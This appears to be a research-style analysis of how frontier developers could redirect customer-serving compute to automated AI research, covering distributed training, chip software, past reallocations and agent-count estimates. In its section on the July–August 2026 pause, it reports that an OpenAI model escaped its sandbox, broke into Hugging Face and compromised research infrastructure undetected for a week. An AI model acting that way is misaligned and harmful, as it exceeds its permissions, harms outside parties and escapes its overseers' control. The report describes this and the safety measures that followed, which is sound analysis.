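### Large training runs

In conventional pretraining, every chip works on the same version of the model. After each batch of data, the machines exchange gradients, update the parameters and start the next batch. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) explains that developers put the machines in a single data centre because these exchanges are so frequent. A slow connection leaves the chips idle after every batch.

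Many serving sites are poorly suited to large training runs. Google designed the network for TPU 8t, its training chip, to link up to a million chips in a single cluster, while a pod of TPU 8i, its inference chip, has 1,152. Developers also spread serving sites out to be near customers. Anthropic's agreement with Amazon includes more inference capacity in Asia and Europe, and Forkast lists further capacity in Memphis and Norway. The Norwegian site has 133 megawatts, compared with over 600 for the Indiana campus that Amazon built for Anthropic. The Norwegian site could run many experiments but would add little to a frontier training run elsewhere.

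The Indiana campus held about 40 percent of Anthropic's computing power at the end of 2025. Including the Mississippi site that probably also serves Anthropic raises the share to about 56 percent. So a large part of at least one developer's fleet was in places that could support large training runs. It is unclear how much of that capacity served customers, and the best training sites are the most likely to be in use for training already.

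### Training across distant sites

Google researchers developed a method called DiLoCo that lets separate sites train one model while communicating much less often. Each site starts with the same copy and trains it on different data for a set number of steps. The sites then compare how far their parameters have moved:

shared change = average over all sites of (old parameters − that site's new parameters).

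The system treats this average as a gradient, uses it to update the shared model and sends the result back to every site. Communicating once every 100 steps instead of at every step cuts total traffic by a factor of 100. A later version avoids bursts of traffic by sending the model in fragments at different times.

*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), by a team at Google, describes a training method that doesn't require all the groups of chips to finish together. A central program waits for a minimum number of groups, gives more weight to those that have processed more data, and lets late groups catch up afterwards. The resulting models performed about as well as those trained conventionally.

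The team also simulated very large fleets in which each chip failed about once a year. With 2.4 million chips, that means a failure every 13 seconds. When all the chips had to work in step, they did useful work 40 percent of the time, compared with 86 percent when the team divided them into 16 groups. With 150,000 chips, the figures were 88 and 99 percent. The simulation is relevant to redirection because a combined fleet could well exceed a million chips, but the team's real tests used only about a thousand.

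Real tests across distant sites have also used fairly small models. *Accelerating Sharded Data Parallelism at Scale with Federated Learning* (2026) describes two earlier efforts. The original DiLoCo work trained models of up to 400 million parameters, and a system called Photon trained models of up to 7 billion across as many as five sites on different continents, with no more than two H100s at each. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that Decoupled DiLoCo trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. The method matched the quality of single-site training and used 236 times less bandwidth than training in which every site updates in step.

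A trillion-parameter model is over 80 times larger than that. At two bytes per parameter, each site would have to send 16 trillion bits for each full exchange, which would take about 53 minutes over the fastest of those links. Faster private connections between large sites would shorten that time. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* models the extra computation and finds it trivial in most cases, but significant with many sites, limited memory and little bandwidth. It acknowledges that the exact amount at frontier scale is unknown. On this evidence, joining a few large campuses looks feasible, but joining dozens of serving sites around the world is much more speculative.

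The same methods could let training and serving share a fleet. A conventional training run stops or shrinks when it loses machines, but Decoupled DiLoCo lets the remaining groups of machines continue. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* suggests using it on spot instances, which are spare machines that cloud companies rent out cheaply and can take back at short notice. A developer could do the same with its own serving chips, adding them to a run when customer demand is low and returning them when it rises. The method also lets different generations of chips work at different speeds in the same run. This would help OpenAI, which Epoch AI estimates had about three of Nvidia's older Hopper chips for every two newer Blackwells at the end of 2025.

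### Software for different chips

Code that runs fast on one kind of chip may run badly or not at all on another. The difficult parts are kernels, short programs that specify how the chip carries out an operation such as multiplying two tables of numbers. A developer that does its research on Nvidia GPUs and serves customers on Trainium can't simply move its experiments to the Trainium machines.

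Anthropic has partly solved this problem. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes a "proprietary orchestration layer" that assigns work to particular chips and clouds. It covers Trainium, TPUs, Nvidia GPUs and AMD GPUs, and according to the company's prospectus it took "years of significant investment to build". Anthropic uses it to lower costs and depend less on any one supplier. It could probably also speed up a redirection, since it already matches jobs to different kinds of chips. But it can't turn a serving site into a training site, and it's unknown how well it runs experimental training code on every chip.

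AI is also making it faster to adapt software. Shan and colleagues describe how OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to write kernels for the Jalapeño chip so that it could run other companies' models. About three months after engineers began working with the physical chip, it was running several large models. The team went from splitting a model across 8 chips to 32 in eight days, and more than doubled the output at some settings in under two weeks.

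OpenAI supplied the performance figures, although Shan and colleagues watched the runs in its laboratory. The tests used simple requests instead of long agent tasks and covered only inference. Training code also has to calculate gradients and update parameters, and small numerical errors can build up over thousands of steps. Even so, the episode suggests that porting work that once took months might now take weeks.

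OpenAI's design uses the same Jalapeño chips for prefill and decode because the balance between prompts and answers keeps changing. This would also help with redirection to research. A fleet with fixed pools for each phase could be badly matched to research agents that read huge amounts of code and write relatively little, while a uniform pool would adapt without new hardware.

### Unreleased models on rented machines

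Serving sites already hold the models that customers use. Redirecting them to research might add better, unreleased models, along with training data and the code for new methods. Copying these to more sites gives more people and systems a chance to steal or learn from them.

AI developers usually don't own the hardware that serves their models. Epoch AI notes that cloud partners own virtually all of OpenAI's and Anthropic's capacity. Forlini reports Anthropic's warning that Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also compete with it, may "gain insight" into its business and compute needs. The warning concerns commercial information, not the copying of models. But a sudden switch from serving customers to training would be hard to hide from the company supplying the power and network.

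Anthropic plans to lease data centres more directly under a programme called Anthropic Direct, though outside partners will still manage the buildings. In the meantime, a cautious developer could keep unreleased models at its most trusted sites and run only released ones elsewhere. That would protect its secrets, but most of the redirected fleet would then be doing research with weaker models.

### Hours, days or weeks

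The switching times below are estimated from these requirements, not measured. They assume that the developer controls the machines. If a cloud company runs the model for its own customers, the developer might have to negotiate with that company before starting the switch.

Agents could begin research within hours if they use a model the fleet already serves. Loading a different model with a trillion 4-bit parameters would take about 33 minutes over a link of 2 gigabits per second, and far less time within a well-connected site. The developer might need several more days to set up enough sandboxes and CPUs, and to find useful tasks for so many agents.

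Reinforcement learning could start using the extra chips within a few days if the developer already has working software for them. Adding an unfamiliar type of chip could take weeks, mainly because engineers would have to check that its token probabilities match those of the training machines.

Small experiments could start within days on chips that researchers already use. Porting them to another chip family would probably take several weeks. They could not run on Groq chips at all, and they probably could not run on Jalapeño during any short redirection.

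A large training run would take the longest to set up. Even at a suitable site, engineers would need perhaps one to three weeks to reconfigure the network, copy the data and find faulty machines. Installing fast links between racks at a site that lacks them could take months. Beam's pretraining lasted 21.9 days, so a developer that closed its service for thirty days would have about eight days to prepare for a run of that length.

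## How have developers moved compute so far?

Developers regularly move computing power from one use to another. Most recorded transfers stayed within research or went to serving customers, and only one comes close to redirecting commercial inference capacity to internal research. OpenAI has published the most detail, including figures on its researchers' agents and on a sudden reallocation in August 2026.

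### Agents inside OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes how much the company's research staff rely on agents. By mid-August, the median member of the research organisation was using over $600 of inference a day at API prices, which OpenAI charges customers whose software calls its models. The 90th percentile was over $7,000. For every eight-hour workday of human labour, agents ran for 3.1 workdays, or about 25 hours. Before June, the agents' total running time was less than the staff's total working time.

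Running time is a poor measure of how much research the agents do. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. OpenAI calls its system a research intern that can do well-defined tasks of up to a few days under direction, and hopes to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

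The two spending figures put a lower limit on the average. The top tenth of staff used at least $7,000 a day each, and the next 40 percent at least $600. Counting the bottom half as zero, the average is at least:

0.1 × $7,000 + 0.4 × $600 = $940 a day.

If the research organisation had, for illustration, 1,000 people, its agents would use at least $940,000 of inference a day. That would be about 0.7 percent of OpenAI's planned compute spending for 2026, which is $50 billion, or $137 million a day. The share could be lower, because API prices include a profit margin, or several times higher, because the heaviest users may spend far more than $7,000. The Next Web's *OpenClaw creator’s $1.3 million monthly OpenAI bill reveals the real cost* describes an OpenAI engineer whose 100 agents cost $1.3 million in a month, or about $43,000 a day.

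How fast the share is growing matters more than its size. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, researchers' spending on coding agents has recently been doubling roughly every month. Epoch AI based this on "breakpoint fits", which allow the growth rate of a fitted trend to change at certain dates. The estimate of the current doubling time comes from the period after the last change, so it depends on where that period begins.

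The estimated doubling time depends on the period chosen because spending rose unevenly. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) read OpenAI's chart as showing a median of about $50 a day in April and $150 in June, little change into July, and then a steep climb to about $600 by late August. The final climb implies a doubling time of less than a month, compared with five or six weeks for the whole period since April. Willison guessed that the jump came when staff gained access to the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra. If so, some of the extra spending could reflect a more expensive model instead of more work.

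Counting tokens avoids that problem. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) found that the median research employee's use, measured in output tokens, rose 56-fold between November 2025 and June 2026. Use doubled about every five weeks over that period, which was before the late-summer jump.

Neither rate can last long. Doubling every month multiplies use by 4,096 in a year, while Epoch AI estimates that the capacity of AI chips to run agents grew only 4.6-fold in the past year. At that pace, agents that started with 0.7 percent of OpenAI's compute would use all of it in about seven months, or eight if the total kept tripling every year. Well before then, OpenAI would have to slow the growth or take chips from experiments, training or customers, the only other large uses.

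### The pause in July and August 2026

In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI model escaped its sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI didn't find out until a week later. On July 20, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down the container service it used for training. It later restored the service with tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.

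Computing power used for reinforcement learning fell sharply after OpenAI closed or restricted the sandboxes that agents need during training. The chips still worked, but OpenAI says teams had to rework their projects to fit the new restrictions. A developer that moved chips from serving customers to reinforcement learning would have the same problem if it had too few sandboxes.

A second restriction had a very different effect. On August 7, OpenAI found preliminary evidence that Astra might have reached the "critical" level for cyberattack capabilities under its own safety policy. From then on, researchers could run Astra only in higher-security environments. Over the following week, the number of GPUs allocated to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2 percent, while the number allocated to other models rose by 17.2 percent, enough to offset about 85 percent of the fall.

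These percentages also reveal how the GPUs were divided. If A is the allocation to Astra-class models before the restriction and B is the allocation to all others, then:

0.172 × B = 0.85 × 0.592 × A, so B = about 2.9 × A.

In the reinforcement learning work that OpenAI analysed, Astra-class models' share of the GPUs fell from about a quarter to about a tenth over the week. Roughly 13 percent of all the GPUs in that work moved to other models, and the total number of GPUs fell by only about 2 percent.

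This is the best evidence so far of how quickly a developer can put freed chips back into use. OpenAI concludes that compute "remains valuable and flexible" under new controls. Its researchers evidently had other experiments waiting, along with the software to run them. But OpenAI was using the GPUs for research both before and after the switch, and no customer gave up any capacity. The figures also show only where OpenAI assigned the GPUs. The replacement experiments may have been less useful than the ones they replaced, since researchers would presumably have run the more useful ones first.

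OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that the company resumed smaller work under stricter controls but delayed some larger reinforcement learning runs for future versions of Astra. It restarted one large run on August 28, more than five weeks after shutting down the container service. New safety and security requirements caused the delay, not a shortage of chips.

Those requirements also use computing power. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that a new monitoring system adds about 20 percent to the compute needed for the work it covers. A redirected fleet monitored entirely this way could do only five-sixths as much research as an unmonitored one.

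### Closing Sora

The closest thing to redirection is OpenAI's decision, announced on March 24, 2026, to close Sora, its video-generation service. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reported that Sora was using a significant amount of compute while all frontier developers were short of it for both research and commercial work.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, linked the decision to research. In an interview quoted in TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI and Disney Are Still in Talks About Collaborating*, he said the company had to concentrate its computing power and product capacity on the next generation of "automated researchers and companies". He compared it to the GPT-3 period, when OpenAI stopped other projects, including robotics, to move their chips and staff to language models. Unlike Sora, which had customers, the projects stopped then were research projects.

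Other accounts suggest that much of Sora's compute went to different customers. Futurism's *Slopped Out*, citing the Wall Street Journal, says that OpenAI wanted the compute for coding and business products based on its next model. In *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, Brockman told Kantrowitz that the company's two highest product priorities were a personal assistant and an AI that solves hard problems, and that it did not have enough compute even for those. OpenAI has not said how many chips Sora used or how it divided them afterwards, so it is unclear how much of that compute went to research.

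OpenAI also gave up fairly little by closing Sora, far less than it would by closing ChatGPT or the API. Sora's downloads had fallen 45 percent by January, according to Axios. The closure did end a deal for Disney to invest $1 billion in OpenAI, but no money had yet changed hands.

OpenAI shut down Sora in stages, even though the product was in decline. The Decoder's *OpenAI sets two-stage Sora shutdown with app closing April 2026* describes a schedule in which the app closed in April but the API, which other companies had built into their own products, stayed open until September. OpenAI could have moved some of the chips earlier as use declined, but it allowed about six months for a complete withdrawal, compared with one week for the transfer between models in August.

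### From research to customers

The clearest transfer moved compute from research to customers. OpenAI launched an image generator in March 2025, and it became popular so quickly that the company ran short of chips. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Going Into the New Year With Some Real Loser Energy* quotes Brockman as saying the company took "a bunch of compute from research" to serve the new users, which he called "sacrificing the future for the present".

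When demand rose unexpectedly, OpenAI moved chips from research to serving users, which confirms that some of its chips could do both jobs. Brockman did not say how many chips it moved or for how long. New users who can't get an answer may go to a competitor the same day, while the harm from delaying an experiment isn't immediately visible to a company. That harm may still be large. Brockman told Kim, in *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, that OpenAI's most intense internal conversations are about how to allocate compute.

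Developers also ration their customers' use. Alderson (2026), in *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab*, describes how Anthropic handled a shortage that was worst when working hours in Europe and the Americas overlapped. Between 5 and 11 a.m. Pacific time, the same task used up more of a subscriber's allowance than it did later in the day. Anthropic wanted to serve customers with the chips it had by moving demand to hours when some were spare. There is no sign that it used the limits to free capacity for research.

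Limits like these could still make redirection easier. Developers size their serving fleets for the busiest hour, so lowering the peak frees chips all day. If Anthropic had cut its peak by a tenth in the first half of 2026 and moved that tenth of its serving compute to research, its development compute would have grown by a little under 4 percent. The gain would have been small, but the company would have kept its customers and could have tightened the limits further in steps. Customers might have had trouble telling this from an ordinary shortage.

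Developers can also limit what customers use by holding back a model. OpenAI told Fortune that Astra came out several weeks late because of the pause and additional safety work, and the company first gave it to a small group. During the delay, its own researchers could use the model, though with restrictions from August 7. OpenAI attributed the delay to safety, not a need for chips. The delay probably freed little serving compute, because customers could keep using older models.

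### SpaceX rents out its chips

SpaceX has gone furthest in the opposite direction, renting a competitor chips that it could have used for its own models. The company merged with xAI, Elon Musk's AI developer, in February 2026 and took over the Colossus data centres around Memphis, where xAI trains and runs its Grok models. In May it agreed to rent capacity there to Anthropic, including all of Colossus 1, the oldest site.

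SpaceX rented out Colossus 1 partly for technical reasons. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, cites a Bloomberg report that SpaceX had trouble connecting the site to its other data centres. According to a longer Chinese account of the same report, 凤凰网科技's *SpaceX对外出租AI算力内幕曝光* (2026), SpaceX had planned to train its most advanced models across three campuses. Colossus 1 was more than ten miles from the other two, and ageing network equipment made the resulting delays worse. It also mixed Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips with some older processors, while the newer sites mostly used Blackwell. In a joint training run, the slower chips would have held up the faster ones.

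SpaceX decided that renting out Colossus 1 was worth more than fixing these problems, and it kept the newer sites for its own development. This supports the earlier point that chips in the wrong place may add little to a large training run. The same chips were still very valuable to Anthropic, which was short of capacity for customers and didn't need to link them to a training run at another campus. SpaceX could also have used Colossus 1 for small experiments or research agents, but it evidently expected that work to be worth less than the rent.

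By November, the main argument about how to use compute was financial. *Musk Admits SpaceX Is Falling Behind in AI* (Faisal, 2026) relays a New York Times report that Musk told staff to prioritize earnings per chip over benchmark scores. Renting chips to Anthropic and Google earned more than developing Grok. *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the rentals brought in more than half of SpaceX's revenue, while the company sidelined projects such as Grok Imagine.

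A developer that keeps a chip for experiments gives up the rent another company would pay for it. SpaceX was behind its competitors and may have expected little from more experiments. A developer in the lead could reasonably value the same chips more highly, so SpaceX's choice does not predict what OpenAI or Anthropic would do.

SpaceX could also take the capacity back. Musk has said the company might need it if compute became extremely scarce, and either side can end the agreements with 90 days' notice, according to SpaceX's share prospectus, quoted by Willison (2026).

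### Changing the split through growth

The largest recorded shift towards research did not take compute away from customers. Based on figures that Kahn and Sacra reported, Anthropic's half-yearly compute spending rose by $6.6 billion between early 2025 and early 2026, and about 79 percent of the increase went to development.

A company growing this fast can favour research by assigning new chips to it, without closing a product, breaking a contract or explaining anything to its users. Taking chips from existing customers becomes more attractive when growth slows, or when a developer wants a large increase in research compute within weeks and can't buy or rent enough in time.

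No developer is known to have withdrawn a major, growing product to free chips for research, so it is unclear how well researchers would use that much extra compute. In August, OpenAI's other models absorbed 17 percent more GPUs in a week. Cutting off every customer would have increased research compute by 37 percent at Anthropic in early 2026, and perhaps by 106 percent at OpenAI in 2025. Researchers might have enough experiments waiting to fill the first few weeks, but after that they would need to come up with new ideas much faster than before.

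## How many automated researchers could the fleet run?

A developer can estimate how many agents its customer fleet could run by dividing the fleet's computing power by the computing power each agent needs, or by dividing the fleet's budget by what current users spend per agent. For OpenAI, the first method gives millions of agents and the second gives far fewer, mainly because real agents use most of their computing power to reprocess text already in their context.

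### The hardware formula

The first method uses this formula:

simultaneous agents = chips × peak operations per second × utilisation ÷ (2 × active parameters × tokens per second per agent)

The unit for chips is the H100-equivalent, which has a peak of 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second. Utilisation is the share of that peak used to produce text. Active parameters are those the model uses for any one token, and each needs about two operations per token. Most large models now use a mixture-of-experts design, which sends each token through only a small part of the network. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model with public weights, has about 1.6 trillion parameters but only 49 billion active ones, according to *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026). The last term is each agent's writing speed.

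OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 gives a worked example, with four assumptions:

- Half the fleet, or 870,000 H100-equivalents, serves customers.
- The model has 200 billion active parameters. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* guesses 50 to 300 billion for GPT-5.
- Each agent writes 50 tokens a second. Commercial models manage about 30 to 60, according to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026).
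- Utilisation is 10 percent.

870,000 × 1.979 × 10^15 × 0.10 ÷ (2 × 200 × 10^9 × 50) = about 8.6 million

At 1 percent utilisation, the fleet could run about 860,000 automated researchers, counted as streams of text that never pause. Real agents stop to run code and wait for results. In principle, the other inputs matter as much as utilisation. For example, a model with half as many active parameters would allow twice as many streams. But outsiders can guess those inputs within a factor of a few, while plausible values for utilisation differ by a factor of 40 or more.

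### Long contexts

An agent's context is everything the model takes into account when it writes the next token, including instructions, files, earlier steps and tool output. A longer context requires more arithmetic per token, which the formula leaves out, and a larger cache to read from memory, which lowers utilisation.

Epoch AI estimated how much text the world's 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips could have produced at the end of 2025 if they had all run Kimi K2.6, a model with 32 billion active parameters. It calculated the time needed for arithmetic and for moving data, then adjusted the results to match 111 real test runs of a nearly identical model. The first two columns below are Epoch's. The others show the utilisation these results imply if every chip counts as 2.53 H100s, and the worked example's result at that utilisation.

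| Tokens read per 1,000 written | World output, tokens per second | Implied utilisation | Streams on half of OpenAI's fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 7.5% | 6.5 million |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 2.3% | 1.9 million |
| 128,000 | 500 million | 0.2% | 160,000 |

So 10 percent is optimistic even for fairly short requests. The last row is too pessimistic for agents, because Epoch treated each request as entirely new. In practice, an agent's request mostly repeats the previous one, so the chip can reuse stored results instead of processing the whole text again. Quilici and colleagues recorded their own staff's use of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and found that the chips could reuse over 95 percent of the input. However, inputs were far longer than outputs, with medians of 88,000 and 413 tokens in tests that replayed this traffic on DeepSeek V4 Pro.

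The memory needed to store all that context also limits the number of agents. In one of the tests by Quilici and colleagues, a server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips held about 43 million tokens of context while running 384 agents, or roughly 112,000 tokens each. A server with the earlier B200 chip held 22 million tokens and ran 196 agents. The B300 server held almost twice as much context with only 50 percent more memory because the model takes up the same space on both servers, which left nearly all the extra memory for agents.

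### Older and newer chips

The AA-AgentPerf benchmark directly measures the number of agents per chip. It replays recorded coding sessions of up to 200 turns and adds agents until the system can no longer respond fast enough, according to Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026). The sessions include pauses for tools, and Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf Methodology* gives a median pause of about one second. NVIDIA reports that a GB300 ran 57.5 agents at once on DeepSeek V4 Pro, at a target speed of 30 tokens a second, while an older H200 ran 1.4.

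That is a 41-fold difference between chips whose peak 8-bit speeds differ by a factor of about 2.5. Some of it comes from tuning, since Nvidia configured the GB300 system itself, while Artificial Analysis set up the H200. But much of it comes from the hardware. The GB300 has more memory, and fast links connect 72 of the chips in a rack, so they can share one copy of a large model, which leaves more memory for contexts.

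The H200 belongs to Nvidia's Hopper family and the GB300 to Blackwell. With three Hoppers for every two Blackwells, half of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 would have contained roughly 324,000 Hoppers and 216,000 Blackwells. At the benchmark's rates, the Hoppers would have run about 450,000 agents and the Blackwells 12.4 million. The Hoppers made up 37 percent of the computing power in H100-equivalents but could have run less than 4 percent of the agents.

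The total of nearly 13 million is for a model with 49 billion active parameters. With 200 billion, it would be closer to 3 million. Even that is probably too high, because many of OpenAI's Blackwells were older than the GB300 and the benchmark's average input of 27,000 tokens is less than a third of the median in the Claude Code traffic. A developer could run agents on its Blackwells and use its Hoppers for small experiments, where their weakness at serving long contexts matters less.

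### What the budget would buy

Suppose half of OpenAI's planned $50 billion compute budget for 2026, or $68.5 million a day, pays for serving customers, and running a model costs OpenAI half what it charges through its API. Epoch AI also guesses a 50 percent margin for OpenAI's models. The median researcher's $600 a day at API prices would then cost OpenAI $300, and the $7,000 at the 90th percentile would cost $3,500:

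$68.5 million ÷ $300 = about 228,000 people

$68.5 million ÷ $3,500 = about 20,000 people

If serving takes only 28 percent of the 2026 budget, as Sacra's projection implies, both figures fall by almost half.

These are numbers of people using agents, and one person may run several. The investor Tunguz reads OpenAI's charts as showing that a typical researcher ran four in parallel. Across the whole organisation, agents ran for roughly 25 hours per human workday. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this total includes the time of subagents, the helpers that agents start themselves. It equals about three agents running during office hours, or one running around the clock. Running several agents per person therefore explains much of the gap between median and heavy users, but little of the gap between the budget method and the formula.

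Spending per agent is more informative than the formula. OpenAI's research staff spent an average of at least $940 a day each, so an hour of agent time cost at least $38 at API prices, or $19 at the assumed true cost. Half of the 2026 budget would pay for at most 150,000 agents running around the clock, whereas the formula gave 860,000 streams even at 1 percent utilisation.

Output tokens account for little of that $38. GPT-5.5, OpenAI's leading model in the spring of 2026, cost $30 per million output tokens, according to Epoch AI's price comparison. An agent that wrote 50 tokens a second continuously would produce 180,000 an hour, which would cost $5.40. Most of the rest probably went on input. Developers charge less for text that the chip can reuse, but input still costs a lot when an agent reads 200 tokens for each one it writes. Some of the money may also have paid for a more expensive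 model.

If agents only wrote and never read, the same budget would pay for about 1.1 million streams at the assumed true cost, close to the formula's answer at 1 percent. The two methods' results differ because the formula does not include the cost of reading.

When an agent pauses for a second or two to wait for a tool, its context stays in fast memory and takes up space that a working agent could use. When the wait lasts several hours, the system can move the context to cheaper storage and give the chip to another agent. A fleet running agents like those in the *Athanor* campaign, which were waiting 87 percent of the time, could support seven or eight times as many agents as streams. But at any given moment, most of them would be waiting for experiments and adding little to the research.

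The budget figures also cover more hardware than the formula's example. At $1.95 an hour, $25 billion rents about 1.46 million H100-equivalents for a year, compared with 870,000 in half of the end-2025 fleet. Scaled to that smaller fleet, 150,000 agents become about 90,000. A reasonable estimate is that half of OpenAI's end-2025 fleet could run between 100,000 and 1 million agents at once, with the lower end more likely if the agents are used the way OpenAI's researchers use them now.

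### From agents to researchers

The number of researchers an agent could replace depends on how fast it works, how many hours it runs, how often its work is good enough to use, and how much help it needs.

Epoch AI assumes a person thinks at about 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. An agent that writes 50 tokens a second is about six times as fast. But a model may use many more tokens than a person to reach the same result, so Epoch also used software tasks from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. GPT-5 needed between 100,000 and 1 million tokens for a task that takes a person an hour. At 50 tokens a second, or 180,000 an hour, an agent does between 0.18 and 1.8 hours of human work each hour.

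An agent can run 168 hours a week, 4.2 times a standard 40-hour week. After also accounting for speed, one continuous stream would do the work of 0.76 to 7.6 full-time people on tasks it can do. The 860,000 streams would do the work of 650,000 to 6.5 million people. If the 150,000 agents in the budget estimate worked at the same rate, they would do the work of 110,000 to 1.1 million people.

Unreliability reduces these numbers by an unknown amount. If half the work had to be thrown away, the totals would halve, but the loss could be much larger for research. METR (2026) notes that the problems in AI research benchmarks are often unlike those at the frontier. Agents might do well on "textbook" or "toy" problems and still be unable to improve algorithms that experts have already optimised heavily. More agents would then solve more easy problems, but could still amount to close to zero researcher-equivalents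 on the hard ones.

The need for human supervision could keep most of the chips from being useful. OpenAI's agents still needed human help with most of the longer tasks they completed. If half of all eight-hour tasks needed 15 minutes of someone's attention, one person could oversee 64 such tasks a day, and 1,000 people could oversee 64,000, however many agents the company could run. That is about a tenth of the lowest figure for the 860,000 streams. Staff may manage fewer in practice, since OpenAI's staff were running only about three agents each during working hours.

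A redirected fleet can therefore add hundreds of thousands of researcher-equivalents only if agents can choose sensible tasks and notice their own mistakes. If they can't, a shortage of human supervisors would limit the developer long before a shortage of chips did. Even 64,000 would still be about six times the combined staff of the frontier AI companies, which Epoch AI puts at about 10,000, including many who are not researchers.

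### Published estimates

Forecasters have counted AI workforces in very different ways. *Situational Awareness Summarized* gives the estimate from Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 report *Situational Awareness*, in which he expected AI to automate AI research within a few years. Dean's *Compute Forecast* (2025) provides the hardware calculations for AI 2027, a scenario in which AI research is fully automated in 2027. 01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026), a post on a personal blog, estimates a worldwide total.

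| Estimate | Workforce | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky, 2022 | Several hundred million copies for a year | The computation used for training runs the copies, at 10^14 operations per second each |
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | Up to 100 million human-equivalent researchers | A few more years of growth in computing power |
| Dean, 2025 | 300,000 copies in early 2027, rising to 600,000 by the end of the year | 6 percent of the leading company's compute, mostly special inference chips; 230 to 430 tokens a second |
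| Epoch AI, 2025 | 7 million workers at OpenAI, with a range of 400,000 to 300 million | 480,000 H100-equivalents serving customers; 19 trillion tokens a day |
| 01.me, 2026 | 6.8 million workers worldwide | $90 billion of yearly AI revenue; 57.6 million output tokens a month per worker |

Epoch reached its estimate of 7 million workers by dividing OpenAI's daily output by the tokens in a human workday. An estimate based on thinking speed gave 80 million, and one based on the METR tasks gave 2.4 million to 24 million. Epoch also tried an older method, which assumes a digital worker needs as much computation as a human brain, about 10^15 operations per second. By that method, OpenAI's fleet would have supported only about 100,000 workers. The model in the worked example needs 2 × 10^13 operations per second, a fiftieth of the brain figure, so much of the disagreement between old and new forecasts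 comes from their different definitions of a worker.

Dean's detailed forecast has 600,000 copies each writing 430 tokens a second, or about 258 million tokens a second in total. Epoch's estimate for OpenAI in 2025 comes to 220 million, from a much smaller fleet. The totals are close mainly because Dean assumes larger models, equivalent to 2 trillion to 10 trillion parameters, all active, while Epoch assumes at most 300 billion. Dean's summary gives a higher, rounder figure of about 1 million copies at 50 times human thinking speed.

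Dean also calculates how much total output a developer gives up to make each copy faster. A thousand of the inference chips he expects in 2027 could run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens a second each, or 1,000 copies at 1,350. The faster copies would together produce about a fifteenth as many tokens. Running fewer, faster copies could still be worthwhile for reasoning in which each step depends on the last, but it would be a poor choice for thousands of separate coding tasks.

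### How quickly the count changes

Estimates like these go out of date quickly because the number of agents a fleet can run has been growing faster than its computing power. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported that capacity to run agents was growing 4.6-fold a year, while 8-bit computing capacity was growing only 2.6-fold. The comparison uses its new Inference Performance Index, which, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic speed.

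Dividing 4.6 by 2.6 gives a growth factor of about 1.8 for agents per H100-equivalent, which appears in the formula as higher utilisation. If OpenAI's fleet tripled in 2026 and improved at the same rate as the world's, the 860,000 streams at the end of 2025 would become about 4.6 million a year later, for the same model and the same kind of work.

The size of this extra gain is uncertain. Epoch's May model estimated growth in inference capacity at 3.4-fold a year, with little difference between short and long requests. Developers may also use the gain to run larger models or let agents read longer contexts instead of running more agents. Each agent would then need more of the fleet, and the number running at once could grow much more slowly than the index.

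## What would much longer reasoning achieve?

A developer could use its freed capacity on a few chosen problems, giving each thousands or millions of times more inference than usual, instead of assigning separate tasks to hundreds of thousands of agents. In 2026, developers tried this on a smaller scale, mostly in mathematics and cryptography, and published some of the costs.

### How to spend more on one problem

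A model can reason for longer before it answers by writing out more intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, where it can correct a mistake or drop a bad approach. When the text outgrows the model's context, software replaces the older part with a summary and the model continues. Some reasoning has to happen in sequence, so a single chain written at 50 tokens a second reaches only about 130 million tokens in thirty days, however many chips are free.

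A developer can also run many separate attempts and keep the best one. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of success, 100 attempts give a 63 percent chance of at least one success and 460 give 99 percent. This assumes that the attempts are independent and that the developer can recognise the right answer. If it can't, it may have to take the most common answer, which is wrong whenever the model repeats one mistake more often than it finds the solution. More attempts also won't help if the model never has the necessary idea.

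Agents in a team can build on each other's partial results. OpenAI used this method in September 2026 to settle a famous question about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Its agents proved that a smooth flow can reach unlimited speed in a finite time. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the agents worked in groups and could message only members of their own group. Staff gave the groups different versions of the problem and encouraged different approaches. They later used Codex to share each group's most useful ideas with the others. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents running at once.

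### Where the gains level off

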